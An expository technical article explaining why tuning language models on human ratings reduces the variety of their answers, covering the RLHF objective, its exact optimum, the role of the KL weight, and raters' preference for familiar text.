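# Mode dropping in language models tuned on human feedback, and why their answers look plausible and safe

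## How models are tuned on human ratings, and what it means to drop a mode

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Developers build these models in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to continue text from a very large collection, mostly from the web. The result is called a base model. In tuning, developers train the base model further to answer questions and follow instructions, and much of this training depends on people's ratings of its answers. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use tuned models.

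Tuning makes a model far more useful but less varied. A base model gives many different answers when asked the same open-ended question a hundred times, whereas a tuned model tends to give a few similar ones that are well formed, agreeable and cautious. Mode dropping is the loss, during tuning, of answers that the model used to give some of the time. The cause may be the formula that tuning maximises, the raters' preferences, the example answers that developers supply, or something inherent in language models.

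### Base models and sampling

A language model, as Korbak (2024) explains in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, estimates a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

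Pretraining adjusts the model to lower its loss, the negative logarithm of this probability on real text. The loss is large when the model gives almost no probability to something people write. If 30% of writers continue a sentence one way and 70% another way, the loss is lowest when the model gives the two continuations probabilities of 30% and 70%, so a base model learns the variety in people's writing.

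A base model is often unhelpful because it continues a text and does not necessarily answer it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, as if writing a list of quiz questions.

To produce an answer, software draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. One different word near the start can change the rest of the answer, so repeated sampling gives varied results. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, nothing changes at T = 1, but the split becomes 94% to 6% at T = 0.5 and 67% to 33%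 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the software always picks the most likely token. Lambert warns that very low temperatures can collapse the samples and very high ones can produce too many malformed answers. A low temperature can therefore make an untuned model look as if it has dropped modes, and a comparison of two models is fair only if their temperature settings match.

### The tuning pipeline

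*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI then used the same methods for ChatGPT, with slight differences in how it collected data.

The procedure begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the training set came to about 13,000 prompts. Training on these examples uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but on far fewer and far more uniform texts. The number of passes through the examples matters for variety. Ouyang and colleagues made 16 passes because the later ones improved human ratings, even though the loss on held-back examples got worse after the first pass, meaning the model became worse at predicting what another person would have written.

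Next, the contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. Contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so the ratings contain a real signal but also a good deal of disagreement.

A reward model turns these comparisons into a score. It is itself a language model, altered so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward r. To fit it, developers use the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons:

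P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give a 50% chance that a rater prefers A, a one-unit lead for A gives 73%, and a three-unit lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. Only differences in reward matter, so adding the same constant to every reward does not change the probabilities. An answer's reward also does not depend on what else the model tends to say, so a joke gets the same score whether it is the model's only joke or one of fifty.

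The last step is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. The model produces answers to a fresh set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The full procedure goes by the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its objective has two parts:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ reference model)

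The reference model is the model from which this step starts, normally the one that SFT produced. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Here it is the average, over the answers that the tuned model produces, of the logarithm of (probability under the tuned model ÷ probability under the reference model). It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. A large weight β keeps the tuned model close to the reference model, and a small β lets the reward dominate. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty because a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and training only to raise its score will lead to bad answers that score well.

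The KL penalty for dropping modes can be small. Suppose the reference model gives four answers with equal probability, and tuning moves all the probability onto one of them. The KL divergence is then the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) sets β, the weight on the penalty, at 0.05, following earlier work. At that weight, the penalty for dropping three of the four answers is about 0.07 units of reward. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a lead of 0.07 means that raters prefer the higher-scoring answer about 52 times in 100. The objective has a known solution, which shows exactly how the reward and the penalty balance.

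Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

Developers have since made the training process longer. According to Lambert, the makers of Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, used about a million SFT examples, mostly written by other AI models, and about a million preference pairs. By 2026 the leading developers were running many rounds of training, and some were training separate specialist models and then combining their skills in one model. A finding about RLHF from 2022 may therefore not apply to a current chatbot.

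### Two variations: DPO and verifiable rewards

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) targets the same optimum as RLHF without a separate reward model. It treats β × log(tuned probability ÷ reference probability) as the reward of an answer and puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula. Training then widens the reward gap between the preferred and the rejected answer in each pair. DPO became popular because it is simpler than RLHF and takes less compute. Basic DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas in RLHF the model keeps producing new answers and receiving scores for them.

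Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces human ratings with an automatic check. The reward is 1 if a mathematical answer matches the known one, or if a piece of code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Two correct solutions earn the same reward however different they are, but the model earns nothing extra for continuing to produce both. Lambert reports that many developers drop the KL penalty in this kind of training because the runs are long, the checks are harder to exploit than a reward model, and the model explores more freely without the penalty. Training then has no explicit term to preserve the variety of the original model's answers.

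### What a dropped mode is

A mode is a cluster of similar answers to which a model gives noticeable probability. Suppose a user asks for a joke about coffee 100 times, before and after tuning, with these (invented) results:

| Joke | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| The coffee that got mugged | 40 | 88 |
| The espresso that felt "depresso" | 30 | 11 |
| The customer whose order never ends | 20 | 1 |
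| The office coffee machine that outlives the staff | 10 | 0 |

Each row is one mode, even though the 88 tellings of the first joke may all be worded differently. Tuning has dropped the joke about the office machine and nearly dropped the one about the endless order. Much of the literature would call this "mode collapse", a term better kept for the extreme case in which one joke has nearly all the probability.

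The zero in the table does not necessarily mean that the model has lost that answer. An answer with a true probability of 1% fails to appear in 100 samples more than a third of the time, so a small sample cannot distinguish a rare answer from a lost one. Some losses are also harmless, since a real base model would have produced some half-finished sentences and stray web text that users don't want.

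The vocabulary comes from image generation. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks, a generator that turns random numbers into images and a discriminator that tries to tell those images from real ones. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced the method, warned of "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator maps too many different random numbers to the same image. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs, this collapse is rarely complete in practice but often partial, for example when the generator produces many pictures of the same dog from different angles.

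*On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) uses "mode dropping" more narrowly, to mean that a model disregards some modes of the data and gives them low probability. The paper contrasts GANs with models trained by maximum likelihood, which effectively rules out mode dropping and is also the method used to pretrain language models. It also distinguishes precision, the ability to produce plausible samples, from recall, the ability to cover the full diversity of the data. A GAN that drops modes can have excellent precision and poor recall, which also describes the coffee jokes well. But a tuned language model drops modes that it had before tuning, whereas a GAN drops modes that were in its training data.

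Mode dropping can occur in one model after a single round of tuning. Model collapse is a separate problem that develops over generations, when developers train each new model on the previous one's output and the errors build up. *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (2025) studies both problems in one system. A single model trained on images of handwritten digits already produces too little variation, and training successors on its images makes the mismatch with the original data worse.

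### Measuring variety

Researchers rarely have a tidy list of jokes to count, so they rely on automatic measures, each sensitive to a different kind of sameness.

The distinct n-gram score measures how varied the wording is in a set of answers. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and the score is the number of different n-grams in the set divided by the total number. It takes little computation but doesn't measure variety in meaning, so 88 rewordings of one joke can score well.

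Sentence-embedding distance measures how much answers differ in meaning. A neural network converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The score is the average distance between pairs of answers. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures of this family on data sets that differed only in the number of categories (variety), in how evenly items fell into them (balance), or in how far apart the categories lay (disparity). Average pairwise distance is the most widely used of the 21, but several alternatives performed better on all three, so small differences in this score between two models deserve little weight.

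Entailment tests measure the diversity of a set of answers by the logical relations between them. A model trained for the purpose classifies whether a sentence from one answer follows from a sentence in another or contradicts it. A set with more contradictions and fewer entailments counts as more diverse.

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) introduces a score that estimates the effective number of different answers. The researcher chooses a similarity function and fills a table with the similarity of every pair among n answers, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing every entry by n makes the table's eigenvalues sum to 1. The Vendi score is the exponential of their Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly that total is spread among them. The score is 1 if all the answers are identical and n if all are unrelated. For the coffee jokes, if two copies of the same joke have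 similarity 1 and two different jokes have similarity 0, the score falls from 3.6 to 1.5.

The Vendi score is more useful than an average distance when there are many modes. Going from four equally common modes to eight doubles the Vendi score, but raises the average distance only from 0.75 to 0.875. Neither number measures quality, so a hundred strings of random words would score as very diverse. Friedman and Dieng therefore advise using the score alongside a measure of quality, which is especially important when one of the two models is a base model that rambles.

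Any of these measures can capture two kinds of diversity, depending on which answers are scored together. Kirk and colleagues, who compared models at different stages of tuning, drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts at temperature 1. They measured per-input diversity, which is how much the answers to one prompt differ from each other, by scoring each group of 16 and averaging the 500 results. They measured across-input diversity, which is how much answers to different prompts differ, by taking one answer from each prompt and scoring the 500 together. If a model always tells the same joke about a given subject but a different joke for each subject, it has almost no per-input diversity and plenty of across-input diversity. If it also opens every reply with the same compliment and closes with the same warning, its across-input diversity falls too.

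## The mathematics of the tuning objective

The RLHF objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. It has an exact solution, so given β and every answer's reward and probability under the reference model, we can calculate how often a perfectly trained model would produce each answer. These probabilities are the target distribution. If the target distribution has only one mode, a perfectly trained model will drop the reference model's other modes.

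### Reward without a penalty

Suppose that β is zero, so that training maximises only average reward. This is the average of the rewards of the model's possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. Any probability on an answer with less than the highest reward lowers this average, so the best possible model gives the highest-reward answer every time. If several answers tie for the highest reward, any split of probability among them is optimal, and all other answers have a probability of zero.

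*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two answers, one of which 51% of raters prefer. An accurate reward model gives that answer a slightly higher reward, and a model that maximises reward then produces it every time, even though 49% of raters prefer the other answer.

Better data would not change this result. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that it holds even if training tries every possible text and the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The problem is the objective, which treats a language model as a device for choosing the best action rather than as a source of varied text.

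Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution is useful even for tasks such as translating a sentence, where one best answer may seem to be enough. They reason that the distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often of poor quality. They also list earlier experiments in translation, summarisation, story generation and dialogue in which maximising reward made text less fluent and less diverse.

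### The optimum with the KL penalty

Write p(y) for the tuned model's probability of giving answer y to some prompt, ref(y) for the reference model's probability, and r(y) for the reward. With Σ for a sum over all possible answers, the objective is:

Σ p(y) × [ r(y) − β × log( p(y) ÷ ref(y) ) ]

Now define a new distribution:

target(y) = ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

Here Z is the sum of ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the target:

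r(y) = β × log( target(y) ÷ ref(y) ) + β × log Z

Substituting this into the objective makes the reference probabilities cancel, which leaves:

β × log Z − β × KL( tuned model ‖ target )

Z does not depend on the tuned model, so training can change only the second term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective therefore has exactly one maximum, where the tuned model matches the target. This result is well known, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof along these lines.

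The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results so the probabilities sum to 1. A large β brings every multiplier close to 1, whereas a small β makes the multipliers differ greatly.

The coffee jokes from the previous section show how slight a preference can cause mode dropping. In this example, the base model's percentages are the reference, and hypothetical raters slightly prefer the joke about the mugged coffee to each of the others. The rewards below are invented, and only their differences matter.

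| Joke | Reference | Reward, relative to the top joke | Raters who prefer the top joke | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugged coffee | 40% | 0 | – | 44% | 88% |
| "Depresso" | 30% | −0.09 | 52% | 30% | 11% |
| Endless order | 20% | −0.19 | 55% | 18% | 1% |
| Office machine | 10% | −0.41 | 60% | 7% | 0.006% |

At β = 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, the target reproduces the tuned model's results in the earlier table almost exactly. Tuning drops the office-machine joke if only four raters in ten would choose it over the most popular joke, even if no rater dislikes it.

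The same calculation applies to whole modes as well as single texts. A mode's target probability is the sum of the target probabilities of all its wordings, so if every wording of a joke earns the same reward, the joke follows the same formula. If the rewards differ and β is small, the highest-reward wordings supply most of the sum, so a mode can remain likely while the variety within it disappears.

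### Tuning as Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, which updates beliefs on new evidence. The rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well that possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the results to sum to one. In their reading, the reference model is the prior, e^(r/β) measures the fit to the evidence, and the target distribution is the updated belief, or posterior.

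To make this exact, they introduce an imaginary yes-or-no observation that a text is optimal. They set the probability of "yes" for each text at e^r, which requires rewards of zero or below. For instance, if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, the posterior at β = 1 is the distribution of the model's texts given that they are inoffensive. Training becomes a form of variational inference, which approximates a posterior by adjusting a simpler distribution to minimize the divergence between the two.

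This kind of update need not drop any acceptable answer. Suppose the only requirement is never to use a swear word. The evidence is then 0 for texts that contain one and 1 for all others, so the posterior keeps all the texts without swear words in their original proportions to each other. Discarding unacceptable samples and drawing again gives the same distribution without any tuning.

Because human ratings are a matter of degree, the size of β matters. The multiplier e^(r/β) equals e^r raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.05, the update is as strong as if twenty independent pieces of evidence had agreed, although the raters supplied only one. Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity. It does so compared with no penalty, but if β is small enough, the posterior is nearly as concentrated as it would be without one.

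A tuned model's answers can lack variety for two reasons. Developers may choose a target that lacks the variety they want, or training may fail to reach a target that has it. These failures call for different remedies, and counting a model's answers cannot show which one occurred.

### Small differences in reward and rare answers

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, argue that the choice of target is usually to blame. They compare the target probabilities of any two answers, A and B. The constant Z cancels, leaving:

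log( target(A) ÷ target(B) ) = log( ref(A) ÷ ref(B) ) + ( r(A) − r(B) ) ÷ β

If the reference model gives A and B the same probability, only the last term remains. The ratio of their probabilities then grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001, which they describe as a common value for β. The answer with the higher reward becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

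In a test on a toy model with 100 possible outputs, training at low β put the probability on the output with the highest reward. At high β, the model covered more of the good outputs but also gave more probability to the bad ones. A larger β therefore preserves variety, but it keeps bad answers as well as good ones.

If A and B earn the same reward, the last term is zero, so their ratio in the target equals their ratio in the reference model for any β. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by a familiar method 99 times for every time it uses an unusual one, and both methods are correct. The target keeps the ratio at 99 to 1 however strong the penalty is. Rare good answers stay rare relative to common good ones, even though both become more frequent as wrong answers disappear.

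This case matters most for verifiable rewards, where every correct answer earns exactly 1. By the formula, weakening the penalty shifts the model toward unusual solutions only if they earn a higher reward than common ones.

When a rare answer has a higher reward than a common one, β determines which is more likely under the target distribution. In one of the paper's simulations, a common output has a reference probability of about 1.7% and a reward of 0.75, and a rarer one has a probability of about 0.26% and a reward of 1. Their target probabilities are equal at β ≈ 0.132. At β = 0.15 the common output is about 1.3 times as likely as the rare one, and at β = 0.10 the rare one is about 1.8 times as likely as the common one. At β = 0.01 the rare one is ten billion times as likely. Only a narrow range of β keeps both in regular use, and that range differs between pairs of answers, so a developer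 who sets a single β for all prompts cannot be within it for every pair.

### How a 60% majority becomes 98%

These ratios become more concrete when the reward comes from people who disagree. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, consider a population of raters in which a share p prefers answer A to answer B. A well-fitted reward model reproduces that share, so under the Bradley-Terry formula the gap in reward is log(p ÷ (1 − p)). Substituting the gap into the target gives:

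target(A) ÷ target(B) = ( ref(A) ÷ ref(B) ) × ( p ÷ (1 − p) )^(1/β)

Suppose the reference model gives A and B equal probability, and raters split 60 to 40. The raters' odds are then 1.5 to 1, and the formula raises 1.5 to the power 1/β.

| β | Target for A | Target for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69.2% | 30.8% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | nearly 100% | about 1 in 4 × 10^17 |

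At β = 1, the model's answers match the split among the raters. At β = 0.1, the model's odds of answering A rather than B are the raters' odds raised to the tenth power. Slocum and colleagues give the example of an 80/20 split, which becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001% at β = 0.1. They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1.

The same thing happens to differences that don't involve minority opinions. If raters slightly prefer one of two synonyms, the target uses that synonym nearly every time. Slocum and colleagues also describe a geometry problem where 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates lead to the answer. By the formula, a model at β = 0.1 would need about 59 attempts on average to try coordinates, while a model that matched the 60/40 split would need two or three.

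The value of β means little on its own, because the target depends only on the ratio of reward to β. Doubling both β and every reward leaves the target unchanged. The table assumes rewards on the Bradley-Terry scale, and a developer who rescales the rewards before reinforcement learning has in effect chosen a different β. Published values of β are comparable only if their reward scales match.

Whether 98.3% is a mistake depends on why the raters disagreed. If the 40% have different tastes, the target nearly eliminates those tastes. If they misread the question or clicked carelessly, sharpening the majority removes errors, as a majority vote does. Slocum and colleagues accept this point. Raters disagreed on about 37% of the comparisons in the data set they used, and much of that disagreement is probably noise. But the formula applies the same exponent to both kinds of disagreement, so it cannot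 remove the noise without also suppressing real differences in taste.

### When the reference model is already lopsided

Real reference models are rarely neutral. Xiao and colleagues show that this alone distorts the result, even when β = 1 and the reward model represents the raters perfectly. With two answers, the target probability of each is then proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by the share of raters who prefer it. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer A, but the reference model gives A only 10% and B 90%. The target for A is 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.36), or about 14%, so the model mostly gives B, which most raters rejected. If the reference model gives A only 1%, the target for A is about 1.5%.

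In the extreme case, the reference model gives one answer practically all the probability, and so does the target, whatever the raters think. This outcome, in which tuning virtually disregards a minority's preferences, is called preference collapse. It is caused by the reference model, whereas the problem in the 60/40 example was caused by the small β. In ordinary tuning both causes are present, and their effects multiply. If the reference model and the raters favor the same answer, both reduce the minority answer's probability.

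Xiao and colleagues measured how lopsided real reference models are, using two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They drew two answers to each prompt in a data set and calculated how each model divided its probability between them. The first answer's share was very often close to 0 or 1, whereas the reward model's preferences between the same answers were much more evenly spread.

This measurement probably overstates the problem for modes. As Xiao and colleagues note, length may explain much of it, because a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A particular answer of 200 tokens is almost always far less probable than a particular answer of 20. But there are vastly more long answers, many of them rewordings of each other, and a mode's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers in it. Both answers in each pair came from ordinary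 sampling, so even the less probable one may belong to a common mode. The experiment shows that exact texts have very unequal probabilities, but it is weaker evidence that modes do.

### Forward and reverse KL

The KL penalty in RLHF is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the tuned model's answers. The forward KL divergence swaps the two models and averages over the reference model's answers. If the reference model gives an answer 10% of the time, the forward divergence grows without limit as the tuned model's probability of giving that answer approaches zero, because the divergence includes the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. A forward penalty therefore seems likely to protect against mode dropping.

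Textbooks support this expectation with a picture. Someone fits a single bell curve to data with two humps. Minimising the reverse divergence places the curve over one hump and ignores the other, whereas minimising the forward divergence stretches it across both. GX-Chen and colleagues object that the contrast arises because a bell curve cannot have two humps. A language model is flexible enough to match a distribution with many modes, and minimising either divergence then leads to the same place. What matters is the target, and a forward penalty changes the target to a different formula:

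target(y) = β × ref(y) ÷ ( Λ − r(y) )

The constant Λ is larger than the highest reward, and its value makes the probabilities add up to one. Two answers with equal rewards, such as the common correct solution and the rare one, have equal denominators, so the ratio of their probabilities is again the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β.

When rewards are unequal, a forward penalty leaves the minority answer more probability than the usual reverse penalty does. In the 60/40 example with a neutral reference model, solving for Λ gives a target of about 89% to 11% at β = 0.1, compared with 98.3% to 1.7% under the reverse penalty. At β = 0.01, the forward penalty gives about 98.8% to 1.2%, while the reverse penalty leaves the minority answer practically nothing. For small β, the forward penalty makes the minority answer's probability shrink roughly in proportion to β rather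 than exponentially, but the majority answer still gets far more than its 60%.

GX-Chen and colleagues add that training with a forward penalty does not amount to minimising a forward divergence from any fixed target, so the textbook intuition has no firm basis here. In their experiments, ordinary training lost variety with either penalty. Xiao and colleagues conclude much the same about the f-divergences, a wider family of penalties that includes both directions of KL. All of them measure distance from the reference model, so a lopsided one biases the result in every case.

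### Whether maximising reward drives out equally good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues report an experiment in which training on verifiable rewards apparently made a model favour one correct answer more than it had before. This should not happen if the target always preserves the ratio between equally good answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if correctly formatted, and anything else earned 0. Across a range of β values, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which was also the likelier answer before training. Unless the reference model already produced one number almost exclusively, these runs lost more variety than the target required.

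*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) attributes mode collapse to expected return, which is the reinforcement learning term for average reward. Each answer contributes its reward multiplied by its current probability to this average, so an answer that the model gives more often has more influence on the next update.

To study this in isolation, they remove the sampling noise and let a model choose among a fixed list of answers. The model stores a score for each answer, converts the scores into probabilities, and changes the scores in whatever direction raises the average reward fastest. An answer's advantage, a, is its reward minus the model's current average reward. For any two answers A and B:

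rate of change of log( p(A) ÷ p(B) ) = p(A) × a(A) − p(B) × a(B)

Suppose a model gives correct answer A with probability 50%, correct answer B with probability 30%, and a wrong answer with the remaining 20%. Each correct answer gets a reward of 1, and the wrong answer gets 0. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.2. The product of probability and advantage is 0.10 for A and 0.06 for B. A therefore gains on B although the two are equally good, and its larger probability then increases its lead at the next step.

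Sinha and colleagues illustrate the effect with a model that moves across a grid to one of two endpoints. Both earn the same reward, but 35 paths lead to one and only 7 to the other. If every path were equally likely, the model would reach the first endpoint 83% of the time. The model found both endpoints early in training, but it ended up going to the one with more paths almost 100% of the time, even though the training included an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping probability spread out. The analogue in language would be an answer that has an advantage merely because there are more ways to word it.

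The argument correctly explains how training can drift, but the claim that average reward makes collapse inevitable is too strong when rewards are equal. If every answer earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the probabilities don't change. In the example above, the drift depends on wrong answers and slows as they disappear. The factor p(A) comes from the training method as much as from the objective. A natural-gradient method, which corrects for how scores translate into probabilities, changes the log ratio of two answers' probabilities at a rate equal to the difference in their rewards, so the ratio between equally good answers stays the same.

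The proof also omits the KL penalty. The earlier derivation shows that the penalty and the pull toward collapse balance at the target distribution, which preserves the reference model's ratio. Sinha and colleagues describe the penalty only as opposing the collapse and needing careful tuning. Their argument therefore bears on how a training run behaves before it settles, or when the penalty is absent or very weak. This includes a good deal of current practice, since developers often drop the penalty when they train on verifiable rewards.

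### Whether a penalised model can collapse at all

One objection is that the multiplier e^(r/β) is never zero, so the target gives some probability to every answer the reference model could produce. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) rely on this reasoning in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. They train two models against each other. One writes subtly wrong steps in mathematical arguments, and the other learns to detect them. Both training objectives include a KL penalty and an entropy bonus. Because the optimum gives every output a probability above zero, they conclude that it cannot collapse.

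The premise is correct, but a positive probability can be too small to matter. In the 60/40 example at β = 0.01, the minority answer has a probability of about 1 in 4 × 10^17. A service that answered the same question a billion times a day would take more than a million years, on average, to produce it once. The office-machine joke is a milder case, but at a probability of 0.006%, it still has less than a 1% chance of appearing in 100 samples.

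The objection would also imply that no language model could ever drop a mode, whatever its training. Language models convert scores into probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero, so every ordinary model gives some probability to every possible text, including random strings of letters. A useful definition has to refer to noticeable probability, and a KL penalty guarantees noticeable probability for a mode only when β is large enough compared with the differences in reward.

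### What the formula leaves open

The target distribution describes a perfectly trained model, and a real model may end up far from it. Juneja and colleagues caution that gradient-based training may not find an optimum even when one exists. There may also be no setting of the model's parameters that matches the target exactly. Developers also stop training early, often on purpose. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often make little practical difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from the reference model. The usual algorithm for RLHF, proximal policy optimisation, also limits how far the model moves at each step.

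Stopping early can leave a model more varied than its target. Xiao and colleagues accept that early stopping reduces the bias but point out that it cannot remove it, because training still moves towards a biased target. The drift that Sinha and colleagues describe can instead leave a model less varied than its target. The formula does not determine which effect is larger in a given model. It predicts that a larger β should preserve more variety, for instance, but Kirk and colleagues found that a larger KL penalty did not restore it.

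The formula also does not describe how the model changes during training. Korbak and colleagues mention that in experiments, average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence as RLHF proceeds, which their Bayesian account does not explain. Such regularities may matter more than the final optimum if developers stop training partway.

The rewards are also unknown. The formula takes them as given, but a reward model only estimates what raters prefer, and a small β magnifies errors in those estimates as well as real differences in preference. At β = 0.05, an error of 0.1 in one answer's reward changes that answer's odds by a factor of about 7. Two jokes that raters enjoy equally can end up with very different probabilities because the reward model's estimate for one is slightly off. The argument about rare good answers depends on exact ties in reward, which are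 normal with verifiable rewards but unusual with learned ones.

Raters have their own biases. Korbak and colleagues note that developers have recruited many of them from only a few countries, and that their preferences may not represent the general population's. The mathematics explains why a slight advantage in reward can be decisive, but not why plausible and cautious answers should have that advantage. If raters score familiar wording more highly, for example, the reward will favour answers the reference model already gives most often.

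## What human raters reward

A small β turns slight differences in reward into large differences in probability, so any consistent preference among raters can determine which answers remain likely after tuning. Raters may, for example, prefer familiar text.

### A preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this habit typicality bias. They draw on psychological research suggesting that people come to like what they meet often and judge easily read text to be truer and better. They looked for the same tendency in HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, so that those ratings could not explain any difference in helpfulness.

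Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured an answer's typicality as its average log-probability per token under each of two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. A high average suggests conventional wording. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model that predicts, from the difference in typicality, which of two answers received the higher helpfulness rating. The weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07, where zero would mean no relationship. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had about a 59% chance of the higher rating. The estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49 when the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness.

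A simpler test covered four preference data sets and five smaller base models. Depending on the combination, the base model gave the preferred answer a higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence of a bias because the pairs were not matched for correctness, and better answers may also be more probable. GPT-4 labelled one of the data sets, and another mixes human and machine labels.

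### How typicality bias sharpens the distribution

Two answers with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Typicality bias removes this protection, because equally good answers no longer earn equal rewards. Zhang, Yu and colleagues write the reward as:

r(y) = u(y) + α × log ref(y)

Here u(y) is the real quality of answer y. The target distribution multiplies ref(y) by e^(r(y)/β), and the typicality part of that multiplier is e^(α × log ref(y) ÷ β), which equals ref(y) raised to the power α/β. Combining the two powers of ref(y) gives:

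target(y) = ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(u(y)/β) ÷ Z

If α is zero, the exponent is 1 and the formula is the same as before. Any positive α raises the exponent above 1, which makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. A smaller β strengthens the effect.

Suppose that α is 0.57 and that raters find the four coffee jokes equally funny, so u(y) is the same for all of them. For simplicity, we treat each joke as a single text.

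| Joke | Reference | Target at β = 1 (exponent 1.57) | Target at β = 0.1 (exponent 6.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugged coffee | 40% | 48% | 86.6% |
| "Depresso" | 30% | 31% | 12.6% |
| Endless order | 20% | 16% | 0.8% |
| Office machine | 10% | 5% | 0.01% |

At β = 0.1 the result is close to the collapse in the earlier tables, even though no joke is better than another. This is the same as drawing whole jokes from the reference model at a temperature of about 0.15. The value 0.1 is only illustrative, because the effect of any β depends on the reward scale.

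### What the test leaves uncontrolled

The table probably overstates the effect, because the regression measures typicality as the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If all answers are n tokens long, the average is the total divided by n, so the exponent should be 1 + α/(nβ). For 20-token jokes at β = 0.1, that is about 1.29 instead of 6.7, and the four shares become 44%, 30%, 18% and 7%. For 200-token answers, the exponent is only about 1.03. Lowering β to 0.01 would restore some of the sharpening, raising the exponent for 20-token jokes to 3.85. The regression is therefore good evidence that helpfulness ratings rise with typicality, but not that the bias is strong enough to cause collapse by itself.

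Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A clumsy sentence or a grammatical mistake makes an answer both less probable under a base model and less helpful. Length could create a similar link between probability and ratings. Later tokens are often easier to predict because the model has more context, so long answers tend to have a higher average probability per token, and raters often favour them. The matched pairs control for neither writing quality nor length. Some of the preference for familiar text measured by the regression may therefore be a reasonable preference for clear or thorough writing.

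Whether raters prefer common answers out of bias or because those answers are clearer, the training target shifts towards them, which encourages mode dropping. The reason matters for the remedy, because if common answers are clearer, correcting the raters' "bias" would mean rewarding worse writing.

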